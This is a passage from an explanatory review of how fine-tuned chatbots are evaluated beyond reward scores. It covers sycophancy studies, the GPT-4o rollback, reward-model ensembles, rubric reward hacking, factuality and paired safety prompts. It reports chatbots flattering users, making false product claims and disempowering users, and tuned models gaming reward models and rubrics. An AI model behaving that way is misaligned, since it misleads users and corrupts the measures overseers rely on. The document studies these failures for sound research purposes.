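Hindsight feedback can also miss false claims about other products, because customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one case, a chatbot tuned on hindsight feedback told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got what they needed and would have had no reason to complain, despite overpaying by $180.

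The experiment is good evidence that training on immediate approval can make a chatbot's advice worse while people keep rating it highly. It can't show how often this happens in real products.

### Which real conversations do users approve of?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or if Claude made moral judgements for the user or took over personal decisions, for example by scripting a message to a partner word for word. Even the most common severe form, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations studied.

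The approval data came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and the same was true for values and actions.

Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average. When the chatbot had distorted their value judgements or actions, approval was well below average, and users often expressed regret. Some users sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". User ratings can therefore reflect a bad outcome if the user notices it before the conversation ends. A user who still believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot endorsed sees no reason yet to rate the conversation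 poorly.

Sharma and colleagues caution that these figures don't show what caused the approval. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The users who leave ratings may also be unrepresentative. Someone who asks for a finished message may be pleased just to get one. The researchers accept that the pattern could reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions rather than a weakness of short-term ratings.

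The researchers also tested a preference model directly. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported disempowerment, for instance by settling a moral question for the user instead of asking what the user valued.

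The researchers used best-of-n to pick answers with a standard preference model, one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Even when it chose from all 32 candidate answers, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially. If a behaviour barely affects a preference model's scores, a researcher can't tell from the average score that a tuned model has started to show that behaviour more often.

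However, the grader was noisy. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes judged identical advice differently only because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Random errors could also hide a modest preference by making real differences look smaller. The prompts were also artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often such answers occur in ordinary use.

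### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described releasing a faulty model partly because users approved of it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained about excessive flattery, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the chatbot had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

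The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update described there added one based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

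The tests before launch gave mixed signals:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those on the model's behaviour.
- In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new version, they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.
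- No test before launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

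OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a later account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for some releases and to give hands-on testing more weight.

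OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users favoured the update or how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem. The company still considers that signal useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The case shows that a serious fault can go unnoticed when real users respond positively and no other test checks for it. It doesn't show that harm can emerge slowly, because the problem came to light within days, partly through user feedback.

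### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to different chatbots, so their results can show cause and effect. They gave GPT-4o different instructions to create a sycophantic version that affirmed the user's views, a neutral version, and a challenging version that questioned those views.

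In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three versions of a model, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to go on talking to, 54.6% of them chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

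A longer experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise, because uncritical support could do harm in those cases.

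Right after a conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling more understood, being in a better mood, finding the conversation more helpful, and being more inclined to act on the advice than people who used the other two versions. A reward model trained on ratings like these would probably favour the sycophantic version.

The later measures did not show a matching benefit. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not feel more understood by other people or become more open to the possibility that they were wrong, and their emotional well-being was no different. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for advice.

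The loss of social satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered that measure as exploratory. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade. The researchers did not check whether acting on the advice turned out well, which matters most for its long-term usefulness. The trial is therefore better evidence that immediate ratings can rise without later benefits than that sycophancy seriously harms the average user.

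### Asking users again later

One remedy is to ask for a second rating once the user has had a chance to act on the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE that does this. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine subjects, such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE asks for an immediate rating. It then checks the user's Gmail for a message on the same subject that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a conversation about a trip. When it finds one, it shows the user the original answer and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

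Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 and raising it in 8. On average, trust fell by 0.38 points on a 5-point scale. Relevance ratings changed even more often, but in both directions.

One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. Both users based their second rating on information they didn't have at first, but a preference dataset would normally contain only the first rating.

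The trial is too small to show how much ratings usually fall. Of the five qualities tested, only trust had a change with a p-value below 0.05 (0.045), and with five tests, one such result could easily be chance. About 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework or assignments, so the findings are weak evidence about careers, money or relationships. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that the user followed the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that a lower second rating may reflect hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome think they should have seen it coming. Taking part may also have made users more critical.

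### The case for relying on immediate ratings

Immediate satisfaction is a benefit in itself. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may want to feel understood, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the sycophantic version of the chatbot made people feel more understood with no measured loss of emotional well-being. For a joke or a bedtime story, a reader's first reaction may be most of what matters. Users can reasonably value such answers even if they bring no further benefit three weeks later.

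Delayed outcomes are also hard to measure. Even with paid volunteers, BITE collected a second rating for only 39% of the conversations it captured. Reward scores are available immediately, but a developer who waited three months for outcomes would often be evaluating a model it had already replaced.

Outcomes depend on much more than the advice. A sensible investment can lose money, and a good recipe can fail because the cook misread it. Randomly assigning people to models prevents systematic differences between the groups, but it doesn't remove this variation. Suppose better advice raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. A study would need about 1,560 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in immediate ratings, it would need about 63 per model. Ibrahim and colleagues found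 a slightly larger advantage in emotional support for the sycophantic chatbot after a single conversation.

People can also disagree about which outcome counts. Suppose an answer gives a user comfort worth +1 today and leads to a problem worth −2 next month. The total is +0.2 with a monthly discount factor γ of 0.4, so the answer was worth giving, but −0.8 with a γ of 0.9. No experiment can decide which γ is right. Someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice may regret it after a week and be glad after a year. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their customers exactly what they needed, which a developer can't do with real users.

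These are good reasons to keep immediate ratings and to be careful with delayed ones, but immediate ratings still don't measure later usefulness. Although customers in the shop rated two chatbots equally, a simple later check of whether the television had the required feature showed a difference between them. Many practical requests have outcomes that are almost as easy to check, such as whether code still runs the next day or whether a customer returns a product. Advice about an estranged parent has no such test, so a researcher who wants to measure its long-term value has to decide whose later judgement to use and how long to wait.

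## Would a better reward model be enough?

A perfect reward model would be enough, because its score would match the reference judgement on every answer. In practice, the question is whether a real reward model can come close enough to replace human evaluators and other tests.

There is a fairly strong case that a better reward model would be enough. In Fein and colleagues' test, newer reward models followed a user's wrong suggestion less often than an old one did. LM Arena's proprietary scorer ranked language models much as voters did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models trained on more comparisons also lost less to over-optimisation. Human raters make mistakes too, so a reward model only has to do as well as a careful panel. Once it does, paying for another panel would add little.

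To be enough on its own, a better reward model would have to match human judgements of the answers that newly tuned models write, including models trained against it. To check this, a developer needs some of the human judgements that the reward model is supposed to replace. Researchers have proposed several kinds of better reward model, and each one corrects some errors and leaves others.

### Averaging several reward models

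An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, most simply by averaging them. If each of m reward models has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

In the earlier best-of-16 example, quality and error both had a variance of 1, so half of the gain in score was real. Averaging five scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 lowers the error variance to 0.68, and about 60% of the gain is then real. Even an unlimited number of scorers would raise this only to 62.5%, because averaging can't remove the errors they have in common.

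Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score from a group of reward models instead of the average. Suppose three reward models give an off-topic answer 2.5, 2.0 and −1.0, and a good answer 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The off-topic answer has the higher average, 1.17 against 0.9, but the good answer has the higher minimum. Taking the minimum makes sense only if the reward models have the same zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

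In one study, researchers trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different random starting points, and made five reward models from each copy. For a given task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet in best-of-16 selection, two reward models built on different copies gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can therefore often select different answers.

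Ensembles of reward models helped. In best-of-n selection of Reddit post summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summaries higher than the SFT model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models trained from one copy of T5, and to 90% with five trained from separately pretrained copies. Averaging the five scores usually worked about as well as more cautious rules, while taking the lowest score was generally worse.

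But the members of an ensemble also shared errors. After PPO against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models rewarded the same changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can detect uncertainty near their training data, but that far from that data all the members may be wrong in the same way. Their largest ensemble members had only 3 billion parameters, but this explanation doesn't depend on the models' size.

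Training several language models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes alternatives that take less, such as adding several output layers to one network or averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models. Judging by the T5 results, scorers that start from the same network are likely to share more errors.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A reward model can instead give several scores, for example one for correctness and one for helpfulness. A developer who needs a single number then has to weight them:

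total = w₁ · correctness + w₂ · helpfulness

Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for helpfulness, and answer B scores 2 and 3.5. With equal weights of 0.5, A wins by 3.0 to 2.75. With weights of 0.4 on correctness and 0.6 on helpfulness, B wins by 2.9 to 2.8. Some systems vary the weights with the prompt, so correctness could count for more in a medical question than in a poem. Separate scores make the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose the weights, and each score has to measure what its name suggests.

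*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary reward models contain the information needed for such scores. Its benchmark, MRMBench, trains a small classifier to read a quality from the internal representation that a reward model uses to calculate its score. In the harder version, the classifier has to choose among three levels, such as incorrect, partially correct and correct. The table shows its accuracy for four of the models tested.

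| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 71.8% | 51.5% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.8% | 72.8% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 70.1% | 68.6% | 43.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 66.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 48.0% | 69.5% | 47.1% | 72.6% | 59.7% | 62.1% |

No model was near the top on every quality. Correctness was the weakest for 12 of the 16 models in the main results, including all four here. The columns may differ partly because of how common each label is. On the easier, two-level version, five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as would happen if the classifier always gave the most common label.

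MRMBench also shows only that a classifier can find the information, not that the information affects the reward score. Still, MRMBench accuracy predicted training results. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons and used each in PPO. For every quality, accuracy on the harder test correlated above 0.8 with the tuned model's win rate. This supports the view that better reward models produce better language models, although ten reward models from two base models are a narrow sample.

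### Judges that reason before they choose

Some generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which might help them detect subtle faults. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether models of this kind that were more accurate on a fixed set also trained better language models.

The task was creative writing. The researchers first trained a reference model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its choices to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges gave only a verdict, while thinking judges reasoned first. At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the reference model more often than the answer-only judge did on a fixed set of human-written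 stories.

Each judge then supplied the preferences for training language models with online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. In seven of eight matched settings, the language model trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference model. The average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In another test, training with a thinking judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better model than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. So higher accuracy on the fixed set usually didn't lead to a better language model, at least by the reference model's ratings.

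Larger judges helped. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. The thinking judges improved less steadily with size, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The reference model is an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, which may have favoured the answer-only results. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it chose the answer-only story 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

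A reward model that judged single pairs more accurately would still miss repetition across stories unless the evaluation also compared answers across prompts. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best checkpoint had the same opening line. A person reading twenty of them would notice, but the reference model compares stories two at a time, so it can rate each one highly even though they all begin alike.

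### Rubrics and stronger judges

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a written list of criteria. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each one, and the score is

rubric score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

People can inspect a rubric, unlike a reward model's hidden criteria, but a language model can learn to satisfy the rubric without writing better answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested it on new questions with rubrics written by doctors, and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

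Both scores rose at first. The reference score, from the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score, from GPT-4o mini, kept rising to 72%. The gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points by step 600.

The researchers attribute this partly to criteria that stay the same throughout training. If "well-organized" earns credit at every step, a model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the question. To counter this, they use rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at each training step. All 16 sampled answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and tests still use the full rubric. This table compares training on the full rubric with leaving out about half of it.

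| Subject and training | Peak reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Average gap between proxy and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine, about half left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, about half left out | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On medicine, stopping the ordinary run near step 240 would have given a higher reference score than the dropout run's later average. A developer who checks the reference score during training can therefore avoid most of the decline without dropout, but wouldn't know when to stop from the proxy alone.

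The medical gain of 1.9 points is also uncertain, because most results come from a single training run each. Yang and colleagues repeated the medical dropout run only with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no gain. The 7-point gain on science is larger than the 3.1-point difference between those runs, but it also comes from one run.

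Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, block removal added a further 0.8 points on medicine and 1.5 on science.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger judge would solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly credited. With the weaker judge, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15%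 and 21%.

The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but the rubric was still incomplete. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

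Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that updating rubrics during training and adding negative criteria can help. Both remedies depend on a person or another model detecting the new fault.

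A more accurate judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. The stronger judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality, but it still rewarded answers that the panel rated worse in other respects, even though it applied the rubric well. No people compared the overall quality of the answers in this study, and the panel may have penalised length too heavily.

### One average preference and many users

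Even a reward model that perfectly predicts the average rater may suit few users. Suppose half of users want a brief answer and half want a detailed one. On the scale used in the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group values a brief answer at 2, a medium one at 0.5 and a detailed one at −2. The second group values a brief answer at −2, a medium one at 0.5 and a detailed one at 2. The formula predicts that, across both groups, raters will choose the medium answer over either alternative about 55% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would score the medium answer highest, although neither group likes it best. A chatbot that gave each user the length they wanted would therefore score lower than one that gave everyone the medium answer.

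*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current scorers recognise individual preferences. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with criteria for what that user wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and those written to avoid them averaged about 1.5.

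Without information about the user, the best scorer, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Larger models weren't reliably better. On questions about society and culture, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.0%, while a related 20-billion-parameter model scored 67.1%. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria and history, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so most of its earlier errors came from missing information about the user.

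The second figure is probably higher than any product could reach, because the answers were written to meet or avoid those exact criteria, and real users seldom provide such a list. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful on average, so a scorer could get some pairs right without knowing anything about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the scorer's input lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues got better results by training a separate model to turn that history into likely criteria, which often worked better than using no history.

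### Errors that scale can't remove

The personalisation results are an example of a general limit. For any prompt and answer, the best guess a scorer can make is the average quality of all the cases that look the same to it. Its average squared error then has two parts:

average of (score − best guess)² + average of (true quality − best guess)²

More comparisons, a larger model or an ensemble can reduce the first part but not the second, which depends on the information the scorer receives. A larger model may store more facts, so it can judge some claims that a smaller one can't. But it can't check claims about a company's unpublished leave policy, or about an event after its training ended, unless someone supplies the information.

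Unlike random noise, this second part doesn't largely cancel in an average over many prompts, because the best guess depends on which model wrote the answers. Suppose 80% of a starting model's confident, precise answers about obscure people are right, and a reward model has learned this rate exactly. Fine-tuning then teaches the language model to write in the same style when it is guessing, and only 50% of such answers are now right. The reward model still scores them as if 80% were right, because the text is of the same kind. More comparisons of the starting model's answers wouldn't correct this. The developer would have to check the tuned model's claims, which would itself be a test of factuality.

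Giving the scorer a source or a search tool reduces this problem, but the scorer also has to use it well. In Gehrmann's test, LLM judges were given the article and still often disagreed with human raters about whether it supported a summary.

Later outcomes are harder to supply because they don't exist when the scorer runs. A developer could train a reward model on hindsight ratings, as Liang and colleagues did in their simulated shop, and use it to predict how new advice will turn out. Those predictions would be reliable only if the new model's advice led to the same results as similar-looking advice in the training data. To check this, the developer would have to follow up with some of the new model's users.

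## How is an evaluation with several measures designed?

A researcher who wants more than a reward score can design an evaluation in six steps:

1. State the claim that the results have to support.
2. Choose a measure and a set of prompts for each part of the claim.
3. Keep the scorers and the test prompts out of training.
4. Have people rate a calibration sample, a random subset of the test answers, to check and correct the automatic scores.
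5. Fix the gates and the main comparison before seeing any results.
6. Report every measure separately, with its uncertainty.

A researcher who looks at the results before choosing the measures can always pick the one on which the new model did best.

### From a claim to a set of measures

"The tuned model is better" is too vague to test. Suppose a kitchen appliance maker has fine-tuned its customer service chatbot. A testable claim is that the tuned chatbot helps more customers fix a fault than the current one, seldom makes serious false statements, doesn't help with dangerous repairs, and doesn't refuse to help with safe ones. Each part of the claim needs its own prompts and scorer.

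| Part of the claim | Prompts | Measure | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More faults fixed | Real requests, with customers randomly assigned to a chatbot | Share of faults fixed, and still fixed two weeks later | Customers and repair records |
| Few false statements | A random sample of support questions | Share of answers with no serious false statement | Engineers with the manuals |
| No dangerous help | Requests to bypass safety devices | Share that the chatbot helps with | An LLM judge, with people checking a sample |
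| No needless refusals | Safe requests that sound dangerous | Share that the chatbot refuses | An LLM judge, with people checking a sample |

The researcher also has to define the terms. Gehrmann points out that definitions vary widely even for a popular measure such as "hallucination rate". Here, the engineers need to know in advance whether a wrong part number counts as a serious false statement. If the evaluation includes a preference comparison, it should use the length controls described earlier.

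### Measuring factuality

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes FActScore, which automates human fact-checking. GPT-3.5 splits an answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, then checks whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. The method needs a good reference text, and a true claim lowers the score if the article leaves it out.

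Tian and colleagues used FActScore to train models as well as to test them. They sampled several answers to each prompt, treated the one with the higher FActScore as preferred, and trained on the pairs with DPO. A higher FActScore after training could therefore have meant only that the model had learned to raise its score. To check, they paid people to count the facts and errors in the answers, using the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore. The table compares the SFT version of Llama-1-7B with the version tuned for factuality.

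| Answers and scorer | SFT model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical answers, people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

Human checkers confirmed a large improvement in both subjects, which is good evidence that the model had not merely exploited the automated checker. Their scores agreed less closely with FActScore, which was 7 to 9 points higher than the human figure on biographies and 3 to 13 points lower on medical answers, where it also overstated the gain by almost 10 points. A passing threshold of 80% by FActScore would therefore be stricter for medical answers than for biographies. Because the human checkers relied on the same articles as FActScore, they could not have detected errors in those articles.

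The tuned model's style changed too. GPT-4 compared its answers to 40 questions with the SFT model's and judged them less conversational 77.5% of the time. Some of the tuned model's biographies also gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Neither change affects a count of correct claims, so a developer who cares about readability has to measure it separately.

Short-answer tests take less work to score than long answers, because each question has one agreed answer and nothing has to be split into claims. The researcher should count right answers, wrong answers and questions not attempted separately, because scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing. These tests measure what a model knows and when it guesses, but not whether it stays accurate over a long explanation, so any conclusion about the factuality of long answers also requires checking the claims in them.

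### Measuring safety with paired prompts

A good way to test for both harmful compliance and needless refusal is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words. For the appliance chatbot, one pair might be "How do I disable the gas cut-off so the burner stays on?" and "How do I cut off the gas before I clean the burner?" The chatbot should refuse the first and answer the second.

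A model that reacts only to vocabulary will treat the harmful and harmless requests in a pair alike. If it refuses everything, it handles half the prompts correctly but never gets both prompts in a pair right. The share of pairs with both answers right therefore measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The researcher should still report separately how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

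The harmful half of the prompts should include rewordings and attacks as well as plain requests. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 0.5% needs to test about 600 independent harmful requests without a failure.

### Measuring usefulness

Rubrics written by experts suit questions with many acceptable answers. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark grades answers in conversations about health against criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion can add or subtract points. In an invented rubric for a question about chest pain, telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points, asking about other symptoms earns 3, and recommending a dangerous dose of a drug loses 8. An answer that does all three gets 5 of the 13 available points, or 38%, but would get full marks without the negative criterion.

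A rubric records what experts expect to help, but a researcher can test what actually helps by giving people a task and checking the result. In the appliance example, the test is whether the dishwasher drains. Randomly assigning people to the chatbots keeps the easier faults from going mainly to one of them. A third group with only the printed manual would show whether either chatbot helps at all.

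Delayed follow-up repeats the check later, by collecting hindsight ratings or looking at records. Missing replies are the main difficulty. Suppose 60% of customers reply after two weeks and 70% of those say the appliance still works. The share of all customers whose appliance still works could be anywhere from 42%, if every appliance owned by the people who didn't reply has failed, to 82%, if none has. Repair records or phone calls to a random sample of these people would narrow that range. Setting the follow-up date in advance prevents the researcher from choosing the date that gives the best result.

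### What a comparison on several measures looks like

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared tuning methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity. Proactivity here means offering safe alternatives when refusing a harmful request. They started with an SFT version of LLaMA-7B. Besides PPO, DPO and best-of-16, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one stage.

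The table gives results on prompts from outside the training datasets. For factuality and conciseness, Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5% | 48.7% | 58.1% | 1.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 62.6% | 33.5% | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 56.1% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
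| DPO | 66.2% | 25.6% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| KTO | 66.9% | 31.9% | 28.6% | 0.9% |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 1.7% |

No method came first on every measure. DPO answered the fewest harmful requests but was the least concise. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, yet best-of-16 answered more than twice as many harmful requests as PPO. Best-of-16 could only choose among the SFT model's answers, and that model had not been trained on the safety data the other methods used. A reward model's quality therefore doesn't determine how safe the resulting system is.

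The PPO results need caution because two appendix tables are inconsistent. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes answers less varied, one table gives PPO's conciseness on these prompts as 58%, while the error rate in the other implies 17%. The tables match for the other methods. If the lower figure is right, PPO was the least concise method, and the paper's conclusion that PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity would not hold.

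The check on the judge was also limited, because the three annotators rated answers from four larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B itself, and none from the tuned models under test. They agreed with the judge on 77.6% of judgements about factuality, 63.2% about conciseness and 98.4% about harmful answers. The judge had also drafted the reference answers for the harmful prompts in the table, and the researchers then reviewed and corrected those drafts.

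An independent scorer should therefore not have written the reference answers, and it should have played no part in training or checkpoint selection. Researchers should also avoid using the test prompts to choose training settings. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty after seeing needless refusals rise on "the evaluation set". If they reported results on those same prompts, PPO's refusal rate partly reflects tuning on them.

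### Correcting an automatic score with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines an automatic scorer's grades for many answers with human ratings of a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the scorer produces its grades.

Suppose an LLM judge prefers the tuned chatbot's answer on 70% of 2,000 prompts. On a separate random sample of 200 prompts, both the judge and people compare the answers. The judge prefers the tuned chatbot on 72% of them and people on 61%, so the judge overstates its win rate by 11 points. Subtracting that error gives

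corrected win rate = 70% − (72% − 61%) = 59%

The uncertainty has two parts, because both sets of prompts are samples:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's verdicts / 2,000 + variance of (human verdict − judge's verdict) / 200)

Each verdict is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the difference is 0 when the judge agrees with people and 1 or −1 when it doesn't. If the judge and people agree on 74% of the labelled prompts, the variance of the difference is 0.26 − 0.11², or 0.248. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The standard error is then about 3.7 points, slightly worse than the 3.4 points from using the 200 human labels alone. At 88% agreement, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends intervals that include the uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set.

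A more flexible version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight λ for the judge:

corrected win rate = human rate + λ · (judge's rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's rate on labelled prompts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. A researcher can estimate the best λ from the labelled sample. The table applies this to the example, and its last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

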